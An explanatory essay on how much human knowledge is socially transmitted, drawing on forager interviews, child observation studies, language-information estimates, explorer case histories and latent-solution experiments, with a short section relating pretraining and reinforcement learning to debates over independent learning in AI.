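# How much of human knowledge is socially transmitted, and what that means for defining independent learning

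## What counts as learning from others, and what counts as learning alone?

Social transmission is the passing of knowledge or skill from one learner to another. Anthropologists, biologists and psychologists study it to explain how people came to have farming, medicine and mathematics, which no one is born knowing. It has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because several definitions of independent learning in AI treat reliance on human knowledge as a failing. Whether that standard is sensible depends partly on how well humans would meet it.

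Heyes (1994), in *Social Learning in Animals*, defined social learning as learning influenced by observing or interacting with another animal, or with its products. Kendal uses nearly the same wording in *Social Learning Strategies*. Including products makes the definition much broader. Rats prefer new foods that other rats have scent-marked, and under this definition a rat guided by such a mark is learning socially even if the animal that left it has gone. A person learning from a book by a dead author is also learning socially.

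Individual learning is learning from one's own trials and observations of the world, without information from another learner. Heyes found the name confusing, because individuals also do the learning in social learning, and preferred "asocial learning". Both terms are still in use.

Heyes's review also compared the known types of social learning with the types that laboratory researchers had long studied in solitary animals, such as learning that one event predicts another or that an action brings a reward. Most of the social types, perhaps all, occurred under conditions similar to those for the solitary types. Heyes took this only as prima facie evidence that the same mechanisms underlie both. But if she is right, learning is social because of where the information comes from, and we can't tell whether it is social by looking only at what the learner does with that information.

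### Kinds of social learning

The kinds of social learning can be roughly ordered by how much of the learner's resulting knowledge came from someone else. In the weakest kinds, another individual only directs the learner's attention. For example, a child sees her brother digging in one corner of a beach and starts digging there too. She has found out where to dig, but nothing about how to do it. Psychologists call this local enhancement when someone's activity draws an observer to the very things that person was handling, and stimulus enhancement when it draws the observer to other things of the same type. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* explains that in both cases the learning itself then comes from chance or from trial and error.

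Emulation is trying to achieve the same result as someone else by any means, while imitation is copying their actions. Someone who sees a neighbour open a stiff jar, and opens her own by running it under hot water, has emulated; someone who copies the neighbour's grip and twist has imitated. Experimenters devised "artificial fruit" tasks to investigate the difference. Gärdenfors (2017) reports in *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* that early results suggested that chimpanzees emulate while children imitate, but later studies complicated this picture. Imitation is most useful when the learner cannot see the purpose of an action. For example, a newcomer cannot tell what each step of a ritual is for by watching it, so they have to copy the steps. Gärdenfors also reports a prediction that learners copy an action more faithfully the more it relies on convention.

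In the kinds of learning described so far, the knowledgeable party need not help, or even know that anyone is watching. Young chimpanzees can take up to four years to learn from adults how to crack palm nuts with a stone hammer and anvil, and the adults rarely correct or encourage them. Teaching is different because the expert does something for the learner's benefit. How common it is depends heavily on how it is defined (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025, *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*). If teaching means something close to schooling, in which both parties know that one is passing information to the other, animals do not do it and some traditional societies may do it rarely or never. If it means any behaviour that makes learning easier for others, including merely tolerating a beginner who gets in the way, it occurs widely in human societies, perhaps in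 all of them, and researchers have also documented it in insects, birds and mammals.

Gärdenfors sorts intentional teaching into five levels: approving or disapproving, drawing attention, demonstrating, conveying a concept, and explaining how concepts relate. When demonstrating a task, the teacher makes sure that the learner is attending, intends the learner to perceive the right actions in the right order, and slows down or exaggerates the parts that matter. Researchers have shown demonstration only in humans, with one doubtful exception among elephants. Explaining how concepts relate also requires a symbolic language, because the teacher has to refer to things that are not there. For example, it is useful to know that a poisoned arrow will kill an animal, even with no arrow or poison to hand. Language also makes testimony possible, which is believing something because someone else said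 or wrote it.

Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2015), in *The Social Transmission of Oldowan Lithic Technology*, compared several of these channels directly by having 184 people learn to make flint flakes like those found in the archaeological record from 2.5 million years ago. Some had only discarded flakes to work backwards from. Others learned by observation, or received basic "ape-like" teaching, teaching by gesture, or teaching in words. The participants formed transmission chains, in which each person learned from the one before and passed the result to the next. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015) reports that, across six measures, transmission improved with teaching, and particularly with language, but not with imitation or emulation.

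The order of the kinds is not a ranking of what works best for every task. In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018), people taught by speech alone did worse at toolmaking, and were less satisfied with the instruction, than people taught by gesture alone or by gesture with speech. Similarly, *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* observed that children learned by watching and imitating in domains where they could see what was going on, and through teaching when the information was abstract. Language, then, mainly adds the ability to learn about things the learner cannot see. The kinds also overlap in practice. Heyes points out that a single action can both draw an observer's attention to an object and serve as a model to copy.

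### Culture and cumulative culture

Researchers in this field define culture as whatever individuals learn socially. In *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2024) counts beliefs, attitudes, skills, norms, languages and institutional rules as culture. People acquire these from their parents, other members of the older generation, their peers, and books or the internet.

A definition this broad includes other species. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes Imo, a young Japanese macaque who in 1953 began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream and wiping off the sand. Within a decade, the habit had changed to include washing them in seawater between bites, possibly for the flavour.

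Cumulative culture is a narrower category, covering knowledge and technique that successive learners improve until no one could have devised them alone. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets out four requirements: an individual changes a behaviour or its product, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats so that one improvement follows another. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs provided by experimenters, but this does not meet the fourth requirement because the tradition does not develop further.

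The standard human example, which Mesoudi and Thornton quote from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, is the knowledge the !Kung need to live in the Kalahari desert. The !Kung have to know which plants are edible and where to find them in each season, how to find water, how to track game, and how to make bows and arrow poison. Boyd and Richerson claim that "no single human individual could invent on their own" a body of technique like this.

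Researchers disagree about how central that claim should be to the definition. Mesoudi and Thornton leave it out of their four requirements and treat it as an outcome that some cumulative cultures reach. They accept that a few other species meet all four, including homing pigeons, whose routes grew shorter as experienced birds flew with naive ones. They did not find any animal whose techniques branch, recombine and acquire new purposes as human techniques do. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, also deny that accumulation is unique to humans. The bumblebee paper directly concerns Boyd and Richerson's criterion. According to its title, bees can learn from one another something too complex for a bee to invent alone. So "cumulative" can mean either that a practice improved as it was passed along or that it exceeded what any one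 individual could invent, and evidence of improvement does not show that nobody could have managed alone.

### A loaf of bread

Most learning combines learning from others with learning alone. A person who decides to bake bread starts with a recipe from a book, a website or a grandmother. She can learn from the recipe to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but she has to learn how that feels by handling dough herself, over several bad loaves. Much of what she learns this way is tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully put into words. She also depends on the farmers who bred wheat over thousands of years and the engineers who worked out how to make the thermostat that holds her oven's temperature, though she may know nothing of either craft.

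Even the baker's practice is partly social. Colagè and d'Errico write that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and they argue that trial and error works best under conditions that a society sets up for it, such as apprenticeship or guided practice. The recipe provides some of these conditions by limiting what she has to try, and a picture of the finished loaf lets her see how far off hers is.

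Bread-making has been a test case in the study of tacit knowledge. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi described how a company's first home bread-making machine produced poor bread. A master baker could not tell the developers what they needed to know, so one of them apprenticed herself to him and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Nonaka and Takeuchi argued that the machine and its manual came to incorporate the baker's knowledge. *The bread-making machine* (2007) disputes this. The researchers made bread with and without a machine and analysed the actions before and after mechanisation. They found that the machine mimicked the mechanical counterpart of only a few human bread-making actions. Some of the rest of its success depended on what other people brought to the process, people the master baker does not need, so crediting the machine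 with the baker's skill overlooks their contribution.

### Three questions in "how much"

"How much of human knowledge is socially transmitted?" combines at least three questions, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

To estimate what share of a person's knowledge came from others, a researcher has to trace what that person knows back to its sources, for example by watching children as they learn or by asking adults how they came to know something. A baker might get a recipe from others but learn the feel of the dough mostly alone. It is hard to say how many facts the feel of dough should count as, so a percentage means little unless its author explains what was counted.

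People learn many things from others that they could easily have discovered alone. A parent tells a child that the oven is hot, for example, but the child could have learned this by touching it briefly. Estimating what share of their knowledge people could have found alone therefore requires evidence from learners who lack the relevant instruction but have the materials and a reason to try. A behaviour that an untaught individual can produce under those conditions is called a latent solution.

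Mesoudi and Thornton suggest that researchers could in principle estimate the probability that a naive individual would discover something, which makes the distinction between learning alone and learning from others a matter of degree. They also explain why no one can do this cleanly with people. Participants already have a huge amount of knowledge from their culture, so they seem better at discovering things alone than they are. Sessions also last a few hours at most, which hides what participants might discover alone over a lifetime.

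The evidence on how much of a society's knowledge one person holds comes from comparing what different people know with everything the society can do. Colagè and d'Errico state that human knowledge far exceeds the capacity of any single individual or generation. Bread is a small example, since the baker, the miller and the oven's designer each know part of what is needed to make it. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reviews the sociologist Harry Collins's stronger view that a very significant form of tacit knowledge is located in society rather than in persons, and that individuals are parasites on it. If Collins is right, even a thorough survey of every individual would miss some of the society's knowledge.

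The answers can vary independently. Imagine a small band of foragers in which every adult knows every technique the band uses. Each adult holds nearly all of the group's knowledge, received most of it from elders, and could perhaps have rediscovered only a little. An engineer in a large city may also have received most of what she knows, yet she holds a tiny fraction of what her society knows. Evidence that she depends on other specialists does not show that she could never have worked out her own specialism, nor does it show who taught it to her.

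### Learning in AI systems

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of mostly human writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model tries actions, such as attempted solutions to a problem, and the training process adjusts it according to the reward they earn. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as some game-playing programs do. If one extends Heyes's definition from animals to machines, pretraining is social learning, because people wrote most of the text, while reinforcement learning is closer to the baker's practice with the dough.

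AI researchers disagree about how much of this a system may draw on and still count as an independent learner, and some count any reliance on human knowledge against it. If independence means owing nothing to others, few human achievements qualify. Mesoudi and Thornton remark that a learner has to master arithmetic before calculus, and hardly anyone invents arithmetic. A mathematician who proves a theorem by herself still uses numerals, notation and probably a problem that other people gave her. The baker's skill doesn't qualify either, although no one else could have trained her hands.

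## What share of a person's knowledge comes from other people?

The most direct way to estimate this share is to ask people who taught them each skill on a list. Anthropologists have done this mostly with hunter-gatherers, many of whom have had little schooling and learned face to face from people in small camps.

### Asking people who taught them

In an early study of this kind, *Cultural Transmission among Aka Pygmies* (1986), the anthropologist Barry Hewlett and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza asked Aka adults, adolescents and children in the Central African Republic how they had learned 50 skills and pieces of knowledge. Parents and grandparents accounted for 84.5% of the transmission, according to the review *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024). *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* adds that fathers generally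 passed food-getting skills to sons, and mothers to daughters. Songs and dances were an exception, as 41% of adults said they had learned particular ones by watching and listening to many people.

*The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* (Lew-Levy, Ringen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 88 Hadza in Tanzania and 70 BaYaka in the Republic of Congo, aged 6 to 65. To choose the skills, the researchers first asked 20 adults in each society which subsistence tasks they considered important. The Hadza named hunting and collecting honey, tubers, baobab fruit and berries, while the BaYaka gave a longer list that included fishing, gardening and basketry. The researchers turned these tasks into 14 questions about know-how for the Hadza and 23 for the BaYaka. They asked people who knew how to do a task whether they had been taught it, learned it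 by watching or learned it on their own, and asked those who had been taught or had watched whom they learned from.

Hardly anyone claimed to have learned alone. Lew-Levy and colleagues estimate the probability of that answer at about 5% for the Hadza and under 2% for the BaYaka. When people credited someone else, they nearly always named a parent or grandparent. The two societies differed more in how they learned. BaYaka participants mostly reported being taught, while Hadza participants mostly reported watching. BaYaka adults regard teaching as an important duty of parents. Hadza adults do not see themselves as children's main teachers, but they make small working bows and digging sticks for children.

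At face value, about 95% or more of what these foragers know about getting food came from other people, and almost all of that from their own families.

### Watching children learn

Studies that observe children directly find a much smaller role for parents. *Social learning among Congo Basin hunter–gatherers* (Hewlett, Fouts and colleagues, 2011) found that children learned mainly from parents before age five, but mainly from other children and other adults between six and twelve. Adults taught infants as young as 12 months, though teaching was infrequent compared with observation and imitation.

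The table compares interviews with observations. The interview figures for the Hadza and BaYaka are Lew-Levy and colleagues' estimates, with men and women combined into ranges. The other figures come from the review by Hewlett and colleagues. Among the Tsimane', who forage and farm in Bolivia, men answered questions about 81 skills and women about 62. "Own generation" includes siblings and cousins as well as friends.

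| People and method | Parents and grandparents | Other adults | Own generation | Learned alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane', interviews with 421 adults | 54–63% | 15–18% | 20–21% | no figure |
| Hadza, interviews with 88 people | 94–97% | 2–4% | about 1% | about 5% of tasks |
| BaYaka, interviews with 70 people | about 99% | under 1% | 1% or less | under 2% of tasks |
| Aka in middle childhood, observed learning | 16% | 27% | 56% | not counted |
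| Aka adolescents, observed learning | 14% | 58% | 28% | not counted |
| BaYaka in middle childhood, observed teaching | 12% | 14% | 74% | not counted |
| BaYaka adolescents, observed teaching | 5% | 9% | 86% | not counted |

The BaYaka rows are hard to reconcile. In interviews, people said they had learned almost nothing from others of their own generation, but when researchers watched children, most of the teaching they saw came from other children. *Where innovations flourish* likewise reports that about 75% of the teaching observed among Hadza and BaYaka aged 3 to 18 was child to child, even though adults were within sight or hearing more than half the time.

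Some of the gap arises because the two methods cover different periods. An interview covers a whole life, including the early years when parents introduce most skills. Observers typically follow a child for four to eight hours during the day. Hewlett and colleagues point out that observers therefore miss whatever parents pass on at night to their children, who sleep beside them until about age ten.

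The interviews also probably overstated the role of parents, as Lew-Levy and colleagues accept. They asked for only one source per skill, and if someone named both a father and an uncle, they counted the father. People may also name whoever they think ought to have taught them. For example, 80% of 50 adult Chabu men in Ethiopia said they had learned spear hunting from their fathers, but only 14% of 28 adolescent boys named their father when asked whom they would prefer to go spear hunting with. These are different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of faulty memory. In a similar study of 20 BaYaka adolescents, fathers received 18.5% of the mentions when the adolescents were asked who had taught them to spear hunt, and 15.9% when they were asked whom they would like to learn from. People may credit their fathers more as time passes, but testing this would require interviewing the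 same people at fifteen and again at fifty.

Whether the teacher was a father or a friend does not affect the share of a person's knowledge that comes from other people. The last column matters more for that question, but the observers left it empty because they recorded only learning from others.

### The practice that nobody counts

The interviews asked about learning alone, but allowed only one answer per task. A woman who watched her mother dig tubers when she was six, and then dug them herself for the next thirty years, would have answered "watching". So the Hadza figure of 5% is the share of tasks for which people credited nobody else, and the share of their learning that they did without help could be much larger.

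Children in these societies spend a lot of time on tasks by themselves. In *Social Networks and Knowledge Transmission Strategies among Baka Children, Southeastern Cameroon*, Gallois, Lubbers and colleagues (2018) asked 58 children aged 5 to 16 what hunting, gathering, fishing and farming they had done in the previous 24 hours, and who had been with them. Over 177 interviews, the children reported 747 events and had been alone for 61.7% of them. They had been alone for 77% of hunting events, but only 12–13% of gathering and fishing events. Many of the hunting events were brief visits to a snare, so the share of time spent alone was probably smaller than the share of events.

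A child may learn nothing from some time spent alone, such as checking an empty snare for the hundredth time. But studies of hunters that Lew-Levy and colleagues cite suggest that practice matters a great deal. In several societies, hunting skill peaks in middle or late adulthood, and it is related to experience even when researchers account for strength and size. Children also practice through play. In Hewlett's *Hunter-Gatherer Childhoods in the Congo Basin*, Aka children aged 4 to 16 spend about a quarter of the day playing. Roughly a third of that play is solitary, though few adults would think of it when asked how they learned to hunt.

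People can also forget who taught them. In *Transmission Networks of Long-term and Short-term Knowledge in a Foraging Society*, Jang and Redhead (2025) asked all 132 residents aged four or over in a BaYaka village whom they had shared foraging skills with and who had shared skills with them, so each link could be reported by both people. People rarely named a link that did not exist, but they often forgot who had shared skills with them. They were better at remembering whom they had shared skills with. The surveys therefore probably miss some teachers as well as a lot of practice, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

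The choice of skills to ask about affects people's answers as much as memory does. Adults chose the tasks for the Hadza and BaYaka interviews, but Lew-Levy and colleagues note that children are more likely to credit other children when asked about something only children do, such as rat hunting among the Baka. The Tsimane' credited grandparents more often than people in most of the other studies did, because the interviewers asked about oral traditions and dying skills.

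All these lists also include only what people think of as skills. They leave out speaking one's own language, which would raise the share that comes from others, and walking across rough ground, which would lower it. The lists count each item once, however much there is to know about it. Correcting for this would require a common unit for very different kinds of knowledge.

### Language, measured in bits

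Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi used such a unit, the bit, to measure what an English speaker knows about the language in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A learner who narrows eight equally likely possibilities down to one gains three bits, because three such questions are enough to identify it. In general, narrowing N such possibilities to one takes log₂ N bits.

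Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that an adult who knows 40,000 English words has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, or 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings make up about 12 million bits of this, or 300 per word. The sequences of sounds that form the words take about 400,000 bits, or 10 per word, and knowing how common each word is takes another 80,000. The sounds of English and its grammar together take less than 1,500 bits. To learn all this by the age of 18, a person has to take in about 1,900 bits a day. The uncertainty is large, with a lower bound of about 0.8 million bits and an upper bound of about 41 million, and most of it concerns the meanings.

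A learner has to get word forms from other speakers. No one could work out by studying dogs that English speakers call the animal "dog" and French speakers call it "chien". The same is partly true of meanings. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, so a child in Moscow has to learn from other people where one ends and the other begins. If all word meanings are local conventions like this one, nearly all of the 12.5 million bits came from other people.

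That conclusion is premature, because a child also learns what dogs are like by looking at dogs. Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound for meanings helps separate what is learned from people from what is learned by observation. It assumes a learner who already has all 40,000 concepts and all 40,000 word forms, and only needs to find out which goes with which. The number of ways to pair them is 40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on down to 1, and its base-2 logarithm is about 554,000 bits, or roughly 14 per word. These pairings are pure convention, so they have to be learned from other people. Adding the word forms, frequencies, sounds and grammar brings the figure to about a million bits, around 8% of the best-guess total. The remaining 92% is some mixture of what speakers convey and what the learner can see for herself, and nobody knows the proportions.

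So even for language, the share that must have come from other people could be anywhere from 8% to nearly 100%, depending on how one treats meanings. In either case, a child has to work out a word's 300 bits of meaning from hearing it in different situations, which is why Mollica and Piantadosi take their result as evidence of how good children are at inference. Learning a word this way is still social learning by Heyes's definition, which depends on where the information came from.

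The estimate shows that every speaker holds a large body of knowledge that they could not have got from the physical world alone. It is of little use for judging knowledge outside language, for two reasons. First, most other knowledge is not conventional. Someone could find out that a certain root is poisonous without being told, because this is a fact about the plant, though whether people would do so in practice is a separate question. Second, no one has a comparable total for everything else a person knows, such as faces, routes and how to catch a ball. Thomas Landauer, in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), put the contents of adult long-term memory at around a billion bits. Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for language would be just over 1% of that. But the two estimates rest on different methods, and a good deal of Landauer's billion bits may have come from other people too, so this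 percentage is not very informative.

### Learning to walk

The strongest case for individual learning comes from the first two years of life. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) recorded infants during free play, whereas most earlier researchers had them walk in a straight line. Those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, which would be about 14,000 steps and 100 falls in a day with six active hours. The infants mostly walked in short bursts along winding paths, and they walked further and fell less as they gained experience.

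The study also suggests why infants switch to walking when they have already mastered crawling. New walkers fell about as often as expert crawlers, but they covered more ground and moved faster. An infant could discover this advantage just by trying to walk, without encouragement.

An adult cannot teach balance by explaining it, and infants learning to walk are too young to understand the explanation. They also don't need to see anyone walk. Selma Fraiberg followed children blind from birth and found that they learned to walk, though later than sighted children (*Insights from the Blind*, 1977). Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has made a similar appeal to infants when arguing about how machines should learn.

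Other people make some difference to how an infant learns to walk. Charles Super (1976), in *Environmental Effects on Motor Development*, described Kipsigis parents in Kenya who deliberately trained their babies to sit, stand and walk. The babies did these things earlier than American babies but were not ahead in skills their parents did not train. Adults also hold infants' hands and clear the floor. This help changes how soon and how safely an infant walks, but she still has to learn to balance from her own steps and falls.

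Evolution also contributes to the infant's walking, by giving her legs, reflexes and an urge to stand up. Researchers call what a learner has before learning begins its priors, and the interviews with foragers had no category for them. A full account of where walking comes from would divide it among other people, the infant's own practice, and her priors. If priors count as knowledge, the share that comes from other people falls for every skill, including those that people are taught.

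### Do newborns imitate?

If babies could copy other people from birth, they would do less of their early learning alone. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (1977) that they can. An adult stuck out his tongue, opened his mouth, pushed out his lips or moved his fingers in front of infants 12 to 21 days old. Judges then watched film of the infants without knowing which gesture the adult had made, and their ratings showed that the infants tended to make the same one. In a second experiment, the infants had a dummy in their mouths until the demonstration ended, and they still copied the adult afterwards.

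The main difficulty with this result is that young babies stick out their tongues when almost anything interests them. In *Exploration or Imitation?* (2006), Susan Jones found that four-week-olds did it more when she played them music. An infant who sticks out her tongue at an adult doing the same may be excited rather than copying. To rule this out, a researcher has to show that the infant does it more in response to a tongue than to other interesting sights.

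Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues made many such comparisons in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016). They tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks, showing them nine gestures or sounds made by a person and two displays made with objects. The infants were just as likely to produce a gesture after seeing something else as after seeing that gesture. The researchers could reproduce the positive findings of earlier studies when they used only some of the comparisons, as those studies had, but not when they used all of them.

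Meltzoff and colleagues replied in 2018 that several flaws in the procedure would make imitation hard to detect, and that the data showed infants imitating tongue protrusion even so. Oostenbroek and colleagues rejected that reanalysis the following year. Jacqueline Davis and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on the 2016 study, then combined 336 results from 33 samples of newborns in *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* On average the infants did imitate, with a fairly large effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But results varied widely between studies, and the variation was explained by which researchers had run the study, not by any of the 13 differences in method examined. Either some laboratories do something right that nobody has identified, or researchers have had too much freedom in how they collect and analyse the data. Since a real effect should not depend so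 much on who tests for it, the safest view is that newborn imitation remains unproven.

This dispute affects the share of knowledge that comes from others less than it might seem to. A baby who sticks out her tongue after seeing an adult do it has learned no new skill, because she already could. And if newborns cannot imitate, they can still learn from other people by listening. In *Cross-Language Speech Perception* (1984), Janet Werker and Richard Tees found that infants in English-speaking homes could tell apart certain Hindi consonants at six to eight months, but most could no longer do so by their first birthday because they had adjusted to the speech around them.

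### Is any single percentage defensible?

A percentage is defensible when it covers a narrow set of knowledge. It is reasonable to say that Hadza foragers credit another person for about 95% of the subsistence tasks they know how to do, and that English speakers got practically all of their word forms from other speakers. Combining figures like these into one number for everything a person knows would require weighting each piece of knowledge, and there is no agreed way to do this.

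The choice of what to count makes a large difference even for one skill. Suppose a baker spends an hour being shown how to knead dough and then practises alone for fifty hours. Her kneading came entirely from someone else if we count skills by who taught them, but only about 2% of it did if we count hours. Both figures are correct, and neither describes what happened better than the other.

More data would not fully solve this, because the lesson and the practice do not simply add together. Fifty hours of practice without the lesson might have produced only a lot of bad bread, and if she had never practiced, she would have had instructions that her hands could not follow. Asking what share of the skill came from each is like asking how much of a fire is due to the wood and how much to the air. A better question is what she would be unable to do if nobody had shown her, though interviews can't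 answer that.

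## What can people work out without being shown?

To answer this directly, researchers would have to raise people without access to what others know and see what they worked out. OpenEvo's *Cumulative Culture* points out that this would be unethical, so researchers look instead for natural experiments, in which people had to live somewhere without the local people's knowledge. They can also give adults, children or animals a single unfamiliar task without teaching them how to do it.

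### Stranded explorers

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that nobody is clever enough to work out, by reasoning about cause and effect, the tools, traps and weapons needed for even one habitat. The paper disputes the view of Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that this kind of reasoning explains why people can live in so many habitats. Its evidence comes from natural experiments in which capable people had to try to survive this way, which the authors call "the lost European explorer experiment".

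In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now Arctic Canada, and the whole crew died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd, in *Culture*, puts the number of dead at 129. The Central Inuit have raised their children in the same region for at least 700 years.

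The Inuit knew a great deal that the sailors did not. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to know that seals keep breathing holes open in the sea ice, and to look for them where snow would muffle his footsteps. He smelled the hole to check that it was in use, felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it with snow and tied a bit of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, and struck when the down moved. His harpoon had a detachable head on a line, so he could hold the seal while it tired. To survive the wait, he needed sinew-sewn clothes made from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. There was no wood to burn, so the lamp in the snow house burned seal fat to melt ice for drinking water. A newcomer who worked out one of these techniques would have gained little without the others.

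In 1861 Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and nardoo cakes, which were made from the spore cases of a small fern. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves. They ate what seemed to be plenty but grew steadily weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in until a search party came. John Earl and Barry McCleary argued in *Mystery of the Poisoned Expedition* (1994) that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and that the local ways of preparing it limited the harm.

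The explorers had learned from other people what to eat, but not how to make it safe. They could hardly have worked that out themselves, since they felt well fed and no one in 1861, including the Yandruwandha, knew about vitamins. Boyd and colleagues stress that people often do not understand why their own techniques work, which is a problem for the view that someone worked out those techniques by reasoning.

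These stories are weaker evidence than they look. Writers choose them because they ended in disaster, and a party that coped on its own would not have become famous. Franklin's men had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning from their tinned food, which would have made it harder to learn to hunt. They had about two years on the island to learn, and for much of that time they could still eat from the ships' stores. There were also over a hundred of them. Boyd and colleagues describe the Central Inuit as living in small groups in a habitat that was unproductive even by Arctic standards, so expert seal hunters might also have struggled to feed that many men in one place.

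Boyd and colleagues contrast Franklin with the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the same island from 1903. Amundsen learned from the Netsilik, the Inuit who live there, how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. But he had a crew of six and had come intending to learn. His success shows that the local knowledge was enough for a small, healthy party, but Franklin's men may also have died for reasons other than lacking it.

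The explorer cases show that intelligent, desperate people did not quickly work out how to live as the Inuit or Yandruwandha did. They provide little evidence about which parts of that way of life someone could have worked out with better health and more time. Researchers have to test one skill at a time to find that out.

### Latent solutions

The archaeologist and comparative psychologist Claudio Tennie developed the main method for finding out what individuals can work out without being shown. He proposed that many animal behaviours that look copied are latent solutions, which an animal can develop without seeing another do them. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to great apes, whose cultures they think consist largely or solely of such behaviours. The rival hypothesis is that apes copy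 at least some of the behaviours in their cultures.

To test whether a behaviour has to be copied, researchers find individuals who have never come across it and give them the materials and a reason to try, but no demonstration, instruction or finished example. If the behaviour appears anyway, it does not have to be copied. For example, some wild chimpanzees use sticks to scoop algae from water. In *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, researchers gave captive chimpanzees a similar problem, and the animals began scooping without having seen it done.

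The method is much more informative when the behaviour appears than when it does not. One untaught inventor is enough to show that people can invent the behaviour without being shown, though researchers often ask for two in case the first was a fluke. If nobody invents it, the participants may be unable to, or they may have been bored, frightened or short of time.

In *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*, Reindl, Beck and colleagues (2016) used the method with 50 British and German children aged 26 to 41 months. They turned 12 kinds of tool use seen in wild chimpanzees and orangutans into games with stickers as prizes. In one game, a child had to dip a stick into a tube to get paint, as apes dip sticks into nests to get honey. Each child tried four games, with one to three minutes for each.

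The children used the tool correctly in 11 of the 12 games. The exception was nut-cracking, where only one child in 15 used the hammer correctly and none broke the nut. Across all games, the children succeeded in 31.6% of attempts. Their success rate was 44% in games based on behaviours that are common among wild apes, but only 19% in games based on rarer ones, so behaviours that are hard for apes to invent also seem hard for children.

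Neldner, Reindl and colleagues repeated the games with two- to five-year-olds, 74 from San communities in South Africa and 77 from an Australian city (*A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, 2020). This time both groups produced all 12 behaviours, including nut-cracking. In two experiments with 66 and 119 children, Reindl, Tennie and colleagues found that older preschoolers can also invent ways of using several tools together (*Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour*, 2022).

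The Australian children invented the behaviours and succeeded more often than the San children, although nobody showed either group what to do. Neldner and colleagues suggest that something in a child's social or cultural surroundings affects how readily she invents. The Australians were probably more used to commercial toys and to unfamiliar adults who set them puzzles. If so, even a solution a child finds alone depends partly on how other people raised her.

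In *Where Does Cumulative Culture Begin?* (2020), Miriam Haidle and Oliver Schlaudt made a broader version of this objection, doubting that a fully naive individual exists. Tennie's approach had tied latent solutions to the individual, but they wanted to treat them as dependent on social conditions and changing with them. Bandini, Reeves and colleagues rejected this change as unnecessary in *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* (2021). The disagreement matters less if we claim only what the tests show, which is that a child can dip a stick into a tube without anyone showing her how. The experimenters had put the right tool in front of her, and the tests leave open what she would do if she had grown up without sticks, tubes or adults.

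### Stone flakes

Many archaeologists thought our ancestors must have copied one another to make stone tools, which would make the oldest flakes evidence of human-like culture. In the toolmaking experiment by Morgan and colleagues, people did better with teaching, but even those who got the least help had finished flakes to examine. Nobody had tested whether people could make stone tools without any help.

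Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested 28 adults in south-western Germany, one at a time, for up to four hours. Knapping means striking stone, or a similar material such as glass, to break off sharp pieces. Each person had a river cobble, a block of granite, a painted half-sphere of glass, and a reward inside a box that a taut rope held shut. The experimenter asked them to get the reward using whatever was there, and never mentioned cutting.

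A questionnaire afterwards showed that 25 of the 28 had never seen anyone knap or tried it. All 25 nevertheless used at least one knapping technique, and 22 made a sharp edge and cut the rope with it, unprompted. On average, participants took 36 minutes to produce a sharp edge, after about 18 other attempts such as pounding the rope with the cobble or untwisting it by hand. Two had never heard of stone tools. One of them held the glass on the floor and hit it with the cobble, the other struck the glass against the granite, and both had a cutting tool within 24 minutes.

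Most of the researchers Tennie and his colleagues asked beforehand had not predicted this result (*Early stone tools were not rocket science*, 2022). It shows that some people can learn to knap without a model, but not how good they could become without teaching. The glass half-spheres were easy to flake, and the flakes differed slightly from ancient ones in the way that beginners' flakes usually do.

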